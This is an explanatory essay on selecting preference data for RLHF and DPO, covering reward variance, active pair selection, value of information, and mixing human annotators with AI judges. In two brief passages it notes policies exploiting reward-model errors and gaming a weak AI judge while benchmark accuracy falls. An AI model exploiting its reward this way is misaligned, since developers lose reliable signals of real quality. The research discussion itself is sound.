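| | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.005 |
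| Second reward model | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |

The second reward model is less accurate but pushes the policy towards A a hundred times as hard. The first uses almost its whole scale to separate C from the other two, which doesn't help a policy that never gives C.

Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the answers a policy is likely to give. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times as long. They also proved that, for policies with a separate parameter for each answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

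An experiment tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model using several reward models. A published reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human preferences. The other answers came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with answers from many language models.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
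|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, with the scores moved closer together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect reward model even worked better than the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy exploited their errors. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. (These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues had built to have low variance.)

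Accuracy matters more if the developer samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model is then always optimal, because the developer picks the same answer whether its score is higher by 0.02 or by 2.

Choosing comparisons for accuracy can therefore miss information that affects the policy. Zhao and Jun's greedy learner stops collecting comparisons of a pair once the winner is clear, but the size of the winner's lead affects how quickly the policy moves towards the winner.

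### Answers the policy never gives

If the policy gives C once in a million answers, the push on C is at most about two in a million, whatever C's score. An annotator's judgment that changes only C's score therefore has almost no effect on training.

This can be true even when the information would be valuable in principle. Suppose C scores 1, while A and B score 0. The ideal trained policy, as before, weights each answer's original probability by e^(score/τ). If τ is 0.05, the factor for C is about 485 million, so the ideal policy would give C more than 99% of the time. But policy gradient learns only from the answers it samples, and it would take about a million samples to see C once. To use the comparison's result, the developer would have to put C into the training data directly.

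There are two exceptions. First, a reward model scores every answer with the same parameters, so a comparison involving C can also change the scores of A and B. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers still ranked 59% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, compared with 66% for the one trained on the policy's answers. Second, the policy changes during training, as the Pong player did, and may begin to give answers that were once very rare.

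### Training on the comparisons directly

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It turns the formula for the ideal policy round, so that the language model's own probabilities define a score for each answer:

implicit score = τ × ln(current probability / original probability)

The full formula also includes a constant for each prompt, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Training fits these implicit scores to the annotators' choices in the same way as a reward model's scores, but by adjusting the language model. Suppose τ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The preferred answer's implicit score is then higher by 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 53%.

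Before training, every current probability equals the original one, so every implicit score is zero. The model therefore initially predicts a 50% chance that the annotator will prefer either answer in a pair, even when one is careful and the other is gibberish. The strength of each update is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, so at the start all pairs count equally, however rare their answers are. Unlike in policy gradient, training on a comparison changes the model even if it would never give either answer. The change helps users only if it carries over to answers the model is likely to give.

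### Selecting pairs with the model in training

A separate reward model and the language model that will be trained on the comparisons may be uncertain about different pairs. To avoid this, *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model itself to choose the pairs.

For each candidate answer, they calculate the gradient of the implicit score, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each parameter. Let g be the difference between the gradients of the two answers in a pair, and let V be the sum of the outer products ggᵀ over the pairs already chosen. ActiveDPO picks the pair with the highest value of

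√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

This favours pairs that would change the model in directions earlier pairs haven't covered. It resembles Fisher-information selection, but uses gradients as the features and omits the factor p(1 − p). V grows after every choice, so near-copies within a batch soon become less likely to be chosen. Lin and colleagues prove that the formula bounds the error in the estimated lead for very wide, simple networks, and argue that the result extends to the networks used in language models.

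A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Lin and colleagues therefore take gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each one to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also scale all gradients to the same norm so that the length of an answer doesn't influence the choice.

The researchers tested ActiveDPO on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Models trained on these pairs generally earned higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs or pairs chosen by two earlier methods, although in one test the rewards were nearly equal by the last round.

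A reward model trained on human choices labelled all the new pairs and also scored the final answers, so the results measure how quickly each method learned to score well under that reward model. ActiveDPO needs a forward and a backward pass through the language model for every candidate. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels usually cost far more than this computation.

ActiveDPO is closer to the final decision than a method that improves a separate reward model. But it still selects comparisons by uncertainty, in this case about the implicit scores, and doesn't estimate how much the language model's answers would improve.

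### Thirty language models and an AI judge

The broadest comparison of selection rules is by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They tested nine rules on the same prompts and measured the quality of both the reward model and the language model trained on each resulting dataset. Their pipeline processes 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt.
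2. An ensemble of small networks predicts a score for each answer. The members' disagreement sets an upper and a lower bound around it.
3. A selection rule picks two of the thirty answers.
4. An AI judge, the language model Qwen 3 235B, labels the pair.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far, and the next batch begins.

The judge rates each of the two answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average wins. The judge's choices matched human judgements 62.7% of the time on a benchmark.

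The ensemble is built on a published reward model, so its predictions were already shaped by earlier preference data that the experiment's label counts don't include. The pipeline also collects one comparison for every prompt, so it never skips a prompt as not worth a query.

### How the rules pick a pair

Three of the rules come from research on *dueling bandits*, a version of the multi-armed bandit problem in which the agent pulls two arms at a time and learns only which one won. In this setting, the arms are the thirty answers to a prompt. Most dueling-bandit methods aim for low regret, so they try to pull good arms even while learning.

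Melikidze and colleagues added two rules based on the *delta learning hypothesis*, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025. According to this hypothesis, the difference in quality between two paired answers matters more for training than how good either answer is.

The following four answers show how the rules differ:

| Answer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.0 | 4.0 |
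| Good | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Poor | −2.5 | −1.5 |

| Rule | How it chooses | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax (bandit) | The pair with the widest range of possible preference probabilities | Good and Uncertain |
| Double Thompson sampling, DTS (bandit) | Draws a random score within each answer's bounds and takes the highest, then repeats for the second answer | Strong and Good |
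| MaxMinLCB (bandit) | The answer with the best worst case, and the opponent it is least sure to beat | Strong and Good |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling, DRTS (delta) | Like DTS, but takes the lowest score in the second draw | Strong or Good, and Poor |
| DeltaUCB (delta) | The pair with the largest possible lead | Strong and Poor |

In the real data, the judge gave the winning and losing answers average ratings of 4.86 and 4.58 with DTS, but 4.75 and 1.97 with DRTS. Avoiding poor answers makes sense for a company that shows both answers to users while it learns, but a poor answer that only goes into a dataset does no harm to users.

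Melikidze and colleagues also tested four rules that don't use the ensemble. One picks two answers at random. The rule from the original UltraFeedback dataset has the judge rate four random answers, then pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin has the judge rate all thirty answers and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen, from Geng and colleagues, always pairs answers from two Qwen models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and assumes without asking a judge that the larger model's answer is better.

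### Different winners on the two measures

For each rule, Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The language-model score averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general answer quality. Before training on the comparisons, the model scored 0.506 on these and 0.290 on RewardBench 2, the reward-model benchmark. The table gives the gains:

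| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DeltaQwen produced the best language model and the worst reward model. InfoMax produced a slightly better reward model than random selection did, but its language model tied for last. A developer who chose between these two by reward-model accuracy would pick the worse one for DPO.

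The claim of equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotations applies to the language model. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed those trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback rule or the bandit methods. The reduction in annotations was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

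The two delta methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, may not produce better reward models than random selection. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated both methods with five random seeds, the average reward-model gains fell to +0.277 for DRTS and +0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result for random selection. The average language-model gains also fell, to +0.114 and +0.101, but were still more than twice the gain from random selection.

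The benchmark for general answer quality, which an AI judge scores, dominates the language-model average. Without it, the gains in the table are 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random selection. DeltaQwen also did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in DeltaQwen's pairs, which all come from the same two models.

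Saving labels this way requires more computation, because thirty models have to answer each prompt before the rule chooses two answers. A pool of only the five largest and five smallest models was competitive with all thirty. A pool of the fifteen largest did substantially worse, probably because those models gave too few poor answers.

### Paying for a label that is easy to predict

The success of the delta methods is hard to reconcile with choosing comparisons by value of information. In the example with four answers, Strong beats Poor with a probability of at least 98.9%, even if both true scores are at the least favourable ends of their bounds. The label therefore provides less than 0.1 bits of information, and the developer could fill it in without asking anyone. DeltaQwen fills in the label for every pair this way, and it had the highest language-model score.

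This happens because DPO needs training examples as well as information. The ensemble already predicts that Strong will win, but the language model starts at 50% and has to learn this from the pair. A good pair can therefore be worth including in the dataset even if its label isn't worth buying.

A developer could find out what the labels are worth by training on the same pairs twice, once with the judge's labels and once with the ensemble's predictions. The labels' VOI depends on the difference between the two results. Early labels could still be valuable for teaching the ensemble which answers are poor, but the developer might stop buying labels once the ensemble's predictions are reliable.

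A large gap helps only if the language model hasn't already learned it. If the implicit scores give the preferred answer a lead of 3, the model predicts the label with 95% probability, and the update is only a tenth as strong as at the start of training. This fits what *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found. It uses implicit scores to pick difficult pairs from existing datasets and reports better results than selection by margin. The two approaches are compatible because a pair can differ greatly in quality while the model's implicit scores are still close.

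### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little or no benefit from active selection. The experiments used *online* DPO, in which the current policy writes all the candidate answers and then trains on the labelled pairs. The selection method, which Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024, first takes the prompts with the most varied answers, then the pairs with the largest implicit gap.

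They tested four language models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Reward models and AI judges supplied the labels. They measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each cycle of selecting and training took about 20 times as long.

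The judge's preferences were also a poor measure of general ability. With a weak reward model as the judge, some trained models won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10%. Active selection protected the smallest Gemma model from this loss of accuracy. With the weak judge, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 12.35% with random pairs, because some of those runs collapsed, and by 0.39% with selected pairs. The protection was much smaller for two other models, and it didn't lead to meaningfully more wins.

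Lin and colleagues had tested the same selection method and found that it sometimes did worse than random selection. They suggest that once the implicit scores are fairly accurate, the language model already ranks most of the pairs with the largest gaps correctly.

The null result therefore doesn't refute the results from ActiveUltraFeedback. Oh and colleagues tested one selection method on answers from a single policy. Those answers probably differed less in quality than ActiveUltraFeedback's, which came from thirty models of very different sizes. Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own answers already make useful training pairs, which leaves little for a selection method to add.

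### Datasets outlive the decision

The main objection to choosing comparisons for a particular decision is that developers reuse preference datasets, so whoever pays for a dataset may not know which models it will train or which decisions it will inform. For example, Razin et al., Oh et al. and Melikidze et al. all ran experiments on UltraFeedback prompts, with different language models and for different purposes.

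The best preference dataset or reward model can depend on the language model being trained. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same language model on different examples, then trained each copy separately on three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best result for the second copy and the worst for the first. Razin and colleagues likewise found that the best reward model varied with the language model. They proved that training with one reward model can be fast for some starting policies and arbitrarily slow for others, while a second reward model has the opposite pattern.

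Choosing comparisons would be easier if some were better than others for every possible decision. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one experiment is at least as valuable as another to every decision maker exactly when the second is a *garbled* version of the first. This means that someone who has seen the first result could reproduce the second by adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the truth.

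For example, suppose two annotators answer the same query, one with 90% accuracy and the other with 80%. If a developer flips one in eight of the 90% annotator's answers at random, their accuracy falls to 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. The 80% annotator's answers are therefore equivalent to a garbled version of the 90% annotator's, and no decision maker should prefer them at the same price.

One direction of the theorem is easy to see, because a developer with the better answers can always add the noise and do whatever they would have done with the worse ones. The harder direction is that if no noise can turn the first result into the second, the second is more valuable for some decision.

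Queries about different pairs are seldom ordered in this way. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the annotator picks the first output in two queries. Garbling a two-way answer involves only two numbers: the probability a of reporting "first" after one answer, and the probability b of reporting it after the other. For the second query to be a garbled version of the first, the equation

p₂ = a × p₁ + b × (1 − p₁)

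must hold with the same a and b under every plausible reward function. It fails if two reward functions agree on p₁ but not on p₂. This is easy to arrange when the queries are about different outputs, since two reward functions can agree on how much better A is than B and disagree about C and D. The reverse usually fails for the same reason, so neither query is better for everyone.

In the earlier example with three outputs, "C or R?" had no value because A beat C in either case. Now suppose a second developer can't use A or B and has to choose between C and another output, D, which is certain to be worth 0.3. With error-free answers, the values are:

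| | VOI of "A or B?" | VOI of "C or R?" |
|---|---|---|
| First developer, choosing among A, B and C | 0.12 | 0 |
| Second developer, choosing between C and D | 0 | 0.10 |

Choosing queries by how many bits they provide doesn't avoid the problem. "C or R?" provides slightly more bits than "A or B?", but collecting it first would favour the second developer. Any rule that ranks all queries is more useful for some later decisions than for others, whether or not its designer had them in mind.

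### Averaging over later decisions

The natural reply is to average the VOI of each query over the decisions that the dataset may later inform, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the first developer will use the dataset with probability w, and the second will use it otherwise. Then "A or B?" has an average VOI of 0.12w and "C or R?" has 0.10(1 − w), so "A or B?" is the better choice if w is above about 45%.

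This is still an ordinary value of information, but the decision is now a plan with one choice for each possible use. If several developers use the same dataset, their gains add up but the annotator charges only once, so reuse can justify buying more comparisons. At a price of 0.15, the first developer alone shouldn't buy "A or B?", but three developers facing the same choice gain 0.36 in total.

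The same approach can guide the choice between the rules in ActiveUltraFeedback. Suppose a dataset will train a language model with DPO with probability w and otherwise a reward model. On the single-run scores, DeltaQwen has the higher average gain only if w is above about 95%, and otherwise DRTS is better. (This treats a point on each benchmark as equally valuable, which a developer would have to justify.)

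The averaging requires a list of later uses and their probabilities, much as Ellis and colleagues' method required examples from the later setting. Nobody can list the answers that next year's language models will give, and an average over today's models may leave out the comparisons that matter most for next year's models.

A developer who can still reach annotators later can also wait until the use is known before buying a query. If the two uses in the example are equally likely, buying the better query now has an average VOI of 0.06. Waiting and then buying the right query raises this to 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.11.

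## Choosing between a human annotator and an AI judge

A developer who doesn't yet know how a dataset will be used can have an AI judge label every pair now and pay people to label the important ones later. This is attractive because AI labels are much cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference label at about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. The developer then has to decide which comparisons people should also label.

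### What a second answer adds

The AI has already answered by the time the developer considers asking a person. The value of the human answer therefore depends on what the developer believes after seeing the AI's answer a. If h is the person's answer,

VOI(human | a) = Σ P(h | a) × max E[U(d) | a, h] − max E[U(d) | a]

This is the earlier definition of VOI, with the AI's answer already known. The net value is this amount minus the person's fee.

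In the earlier example, output A is worth 0.6, and output B is worth 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise. Suppose the AI judge is right 80% of the time, a person is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

If the AI picks B, the probability that B is the good version rises to 73%, and the developer would give B. A person contradicts the AI in 31.8% of these cases. When that happens, B's expected value drops to 0.36, so the developer gains 0.24 by going back to A. The human answer is therefore worth 0.318 × 0.24 = 0.076.

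If the AI picks A, the developer would give A. A person picks B 21.4% of the time, but this raises B's expected value only to 0.62, which is 0.02 above A's. The human answer is therefore worth 0.214 × 0.02 = 0.004.

At a fee of 0.02, the developer should ask a person only when the AI picks B. The table compares this plan with three others, treating the AI's answer as free:

| Plan | Value of the answers | Average fee | Net value |
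|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge only | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Person for a random 44% of comparisons | 0.064 | 0.009 | 0.055 |
| Person for every comparison | 0.084 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| Person only when the AI picks B | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.073 |

If a person answers every comparison, the AI's answers add nothing, because the developer follows the person whatever the AI picked. The AI judge is useful because it shows where a human answer could change the decision. Its confidence wouldn't show this, since the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases.

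### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

Assuming that the AI and the person err independently is optimistic, because an answer that sounds expert but contains a subtle error could fool both. Suppose the person is still right 90% of the time when the AI is right, but repeats half of the AI's mistakes. After the AI picks B, the human answer is worth 0.033 instead of 0.076. Its value falls below the 0.02 fee if the person repeats more than about 62% of the AI's mistakes, and reaches zero at 80%.

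The person in this calculation also becomes less accurate overall. If their overall accuracy instead stays at 90%, shared mistakes can raise or lower the value of the human answer, depending on which response the AI picks. Suppose the person is wrong only on comparisons that the AI also gets wrong. The human answer is then worth 0.055 after the AI picks B, less than before, but its value after the AI picks A rises from 0.004 to 0.021, because a person who contradicts the AI is now always right. A developer therefore needs to know how often people are right when they disagree with the judge, which can't be worked out from their overall accuracy alone.

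Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and AI preference data as the opposite. Noise averages out over several annotators. Three people who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, have a combined VOI of 0.083, almost as much as one person who is right 90% of the time. If an AI judge repeats its mistakes, its VOI stays at 0.048 however many times the developer asks the same question. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) notes that known biases of AI judges include favouring an answer for its position or length.

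### Finding the labels the AI gets wrong

The example assumes that the developer knows how accurate the judge is, but in practice they have to estimate where the judge's labels are likely to be wrong. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a routing problem in which people label selected comparisons, an AI labels the rest, and training uses both.

*RLTHF* (2025) starts with AI labels for everything and asks people to correct the hard cases. In its main tests, people labelled 6% of a dataset of conversations and 7% of a dataset of Reddit summaries. A reward model trained on the corrected data then relabelled the whole dataset, and a language model trained on the result with DPO. The baselines, with GPT-4o as the AI labeller, had these win rates:

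| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with the same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On summaries, replacing every AI label with a human one raised the win rate by one point, so most of those human labels can't have helped much. The targeted method beat all three baselines, including the one that used only human labels, on both datasets.

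A few human labels did better than a full set, even though more information can't hurt an ideal decision maker. *RLTHF* attributes this to noise and bias in the human labels, which its reward model partly removes. But the random baseline trained DPO directly on its human labels, without the relabelling step. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right pairs from the benefit of cleaning the labels.

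In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) estimate the error in each AI label by checking it against other AI models. Let p be the probability that a small language model gives to the first answer being preferred, and let μ be the average probability from three reference models. The expected squared error of the small model's label is

error = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If p is 0.9, the error is 0.09 when μ is also 0.9 and 0.49 when μ is 0.4. If p is 0.5, the error is 0.25 whatever the value of μ. A confident label that disagrees with the reference models therefore goes to a human annotator before an uncertain label does, which is the reverse of uncertainty sampling.

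The formula can also be written as (p − μ)² + μ(1 − μ). The first term measures how much the AI label disagrees with the reference models, and the second measures how unpredictable the answer is, which is highest when μ = 0.5. If all the models correctly predict a 50% chance, the error is still 0.25, so this rule can use a human answer on a near-tie. It also misses any mistake that all four models share.

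Ding and colleagues want the labels to represent many different people, so they multiply each error by two weights before choosing what to ask about. One weight favours people whom the application prioritises, and the other favours people whose preferences the AI currently predicts badly. With the settings in their main test, someone whose labels score 0.75 for accuracy gets about 1.6 times the weight of someone at 0.85.

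They tested this on four collections of synthetic personas. By correcting 20% of the labels, the new method closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between a policy trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels. BAL-PM, which combines information gain with diverse prompts, closed 50% to 59%. The absolute differences are small, with the new method predicting preferences only 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points better than BAL-PM.

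Thirteen people also ranked answers from four of the trained policies by how well the answers suited a given persona. The policy with 20% true labels had about the same average rank as the one with all true labels, though it came first less often (27% against 38%). But the true labels came from the synthetic datasets, so the experiment didn't include the mistakes that real annotators make.

### Annotators with different prices and reliability

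An AI judge and a human expert can be treated as two annotators among many, each with its own price and reliability. Most reward models are instead trained as if all answers came from one annotator. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) notes that three well-known projects did this even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

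In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023), the pairs are random and the learner chooses only which annotator to ask. It picks the one whose answer it expects to bring its beliefs about the reward closest to the truth. Barnett and colleagues call this the value of information, but their score measures error in the reward's weights, not the quality of a decision. With squared error, the two are the same only if the decision is itself an estimate of those weights. The score also leaves out the price of asking each annotator.

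Freedman and colleagues include both the decision and the price in what they call a *hidden utility bandit*. It has a set of items with unknown utilities, several arms that produce those items at random, and several annotators. In each round, the agent does one of two things:

- It pulls an arm, sees which item comes out, and earns the item's utility without seeing how much that is.
- It pays an annotator to compare two random items, and earns nothing else in that round.

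The agent tries to maximise its total utility minus the fees, with later rounds counting for less. The method, *active teacher selection* (ATS), treats the problem as a POMDP, as Boutilier did for interviews. Before each action, ATS simulates many possible sequences of pulls and questions. It estimates the value after each sequence ends by assuming the agent keeps pulling the arm that looks best.

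In the main test, the agent recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers, and the annotators are three professors. Suppose benchmark papers have a relevance of 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. If application papers have a relevance of 8, the first conference is better, with an average relevance of 6.6 compared to 5.6. If their relevance is 6, the second is better, with an average of 5.2 compared to 5.0.

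Application papers beat benchmark papers in both cases, so a professor who never makes mistakes gives the same answer in each. Occasional mistakes help show how large the gap between the two kinds of paper is, so Freedman and colleagues conclude that asking a less reliable professor is sometimes more informative.

This advantage is hard to use with their numbers, though. The middle professor has a reliability of 0.01, and would prefer the application paper 50.7% of the time in the first case and 50.2% in the second. That difference would take around 40,000 answers to reach two standard errors, but each run lasted only 1,000 rounds.

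ATS earned the most reward over 25 runs on each of 20 such problems. Methods that explored for a fixed 100 or 200 rounds found the best conference about as often as ATS but earned less reward. An agent that could choose when to ask but not whom usually failed to find the best conference.

These comparisons favoured ATS. One of the three professors answered at random, the middle one answered nearly at random, and the third was almost always right, but the fixed-schedule methods asked only the middle one. The test shows that avoiding useless annotators helps, but not how much selection would help when one annotator is right 80% of the time and another 90%.

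Freedman and colleagues also simulated a vaccine trial in which the "annotators" were Covid tests, priced from $1.20 for a symptom survey to $62 for a PCR test. ATS found the better of two vaccines with few tests, but an agent that gave out vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward on average. Judged by the agent's stated goal, the tests weren't worth their cost. They did help with the trial's other aim, identifying the better vaccine, but the reward didn't include the value of that knowledge to later patients.

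The agent needs an estimate of each annotator's reliability, which developers can get by having every annotator compare the same pair. If an annotator picks the better item with probability P, their reliability is proportional to ln(P/(1 − P)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time on that pair is about 1.6 times as reliable as one who is right 80% of the time.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are random and become less common as the gap between two items grows. An AI judge that always favours longer answers doesn't meet this assumption. It may look highly reliable on pairs where the longer answer is better, but be consistently wrong on others.

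### Choosing the pair and the annotator together

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) select the comparison and the annotator in one step, and let reliability vary by topic. A lawyer might be reliable on legal questions and much less so on music. For each combination, they calculate how much the answer would raise the determinant of the Fisher information, as in D-optimality. The determinant grows by the factor

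1 + β² p(1 − p) × zᵀH⁻¹z

Here β is the annotator's reliability on the topic, p is the probability that they prefer the first output, z is the difference between the outputs' features, and H is the information collected so far.

For a given pair, the choice of annotator affects only β²p(1 − p). This is largest for an annotator who would pick the better output about 92% of the time. The ideal β is 2.4 if one output leads by 1, and 0.8 if it leads by 3. The method therefore tends to send close pairs to reliable annotators and easy pairs to less reliable ones.

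Liu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 20 annotators and on PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. In the PRISM test, each reward model chose the answer to a question from two to four options, and the table gives the average human score of the chosen answers. The learner selected comparisons in batches of 50 or 100.

| What the learner chose | Reward error in the simulation | Human score, batches of 50 | Human score, batches of 100 |
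|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparisons only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Annotators only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, choosing the comparisons reduced the error more than choosing the annotators did. On PRISM, choosing only the comparisons led to worse answers than random selection. Choosing both comparisons and annotators gave the best answers, but beat random selection by one point or less.

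The method also limits the number of answers rather than the money spent, so an answer from a $10 expert would count the same as one from a one-cent AI judge. In their 2026 survey, Liu, Shi and Sun generalise the approach to any acquisition function that scores a comparison and an annotator together, such as information gain. A developer could divide such a score by the annotator's price, but this would maximise information per dollar, whether or not that information affected a decision.

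### Human and AI labels in 2026

A simpler question is whether to spend a whole budget on human labels or on AI labels. *Human or Synthetic?* compares the two at equal cost, assuming $1.30 for each human label. AI labels did better at small budgets. At larger budgets, human labels caught up on helpfulness but not on summarisation. The pattern held at every assumed price from $1.00 to $1.60. This comparison evaluates each source as a whole, so a few well-chosen human labels could still be worth buying where AI labels do better overall.

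*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large reward-model dataset that combines human and AI annotation. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human work, spending ten seconds to five minutes on each pair. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, verifying 500,000 pairs would cost at most $350,000.

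Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs brought steady gains. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attributes most of the improvement to the human work, which accounts for a couple of percent of the final data. But the largest gains came in the automatic stage, so the human work must have contributed to them indirectly.

Such published recipes may not reflect how the leading language models are trained. Lambert notes that many academic studies replace human labels with AI labels and report strong results, but less is known about industry practice. He thinks researchers have not fully established where AI labels work better, and he expects that AI labels will never completely replace human ones.

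Lambert adds that the cost of human labour stays roughly constant while AI judges keep getting better and cheaper. In the A/B example, if the AI judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, an independent answer from a person who is right 90% of the time has a VOI of zero, whichever output the AI picks. The developer would still need a trustworthy way to measure the judge's accuracy, which for qualities like tact probably means asking people.
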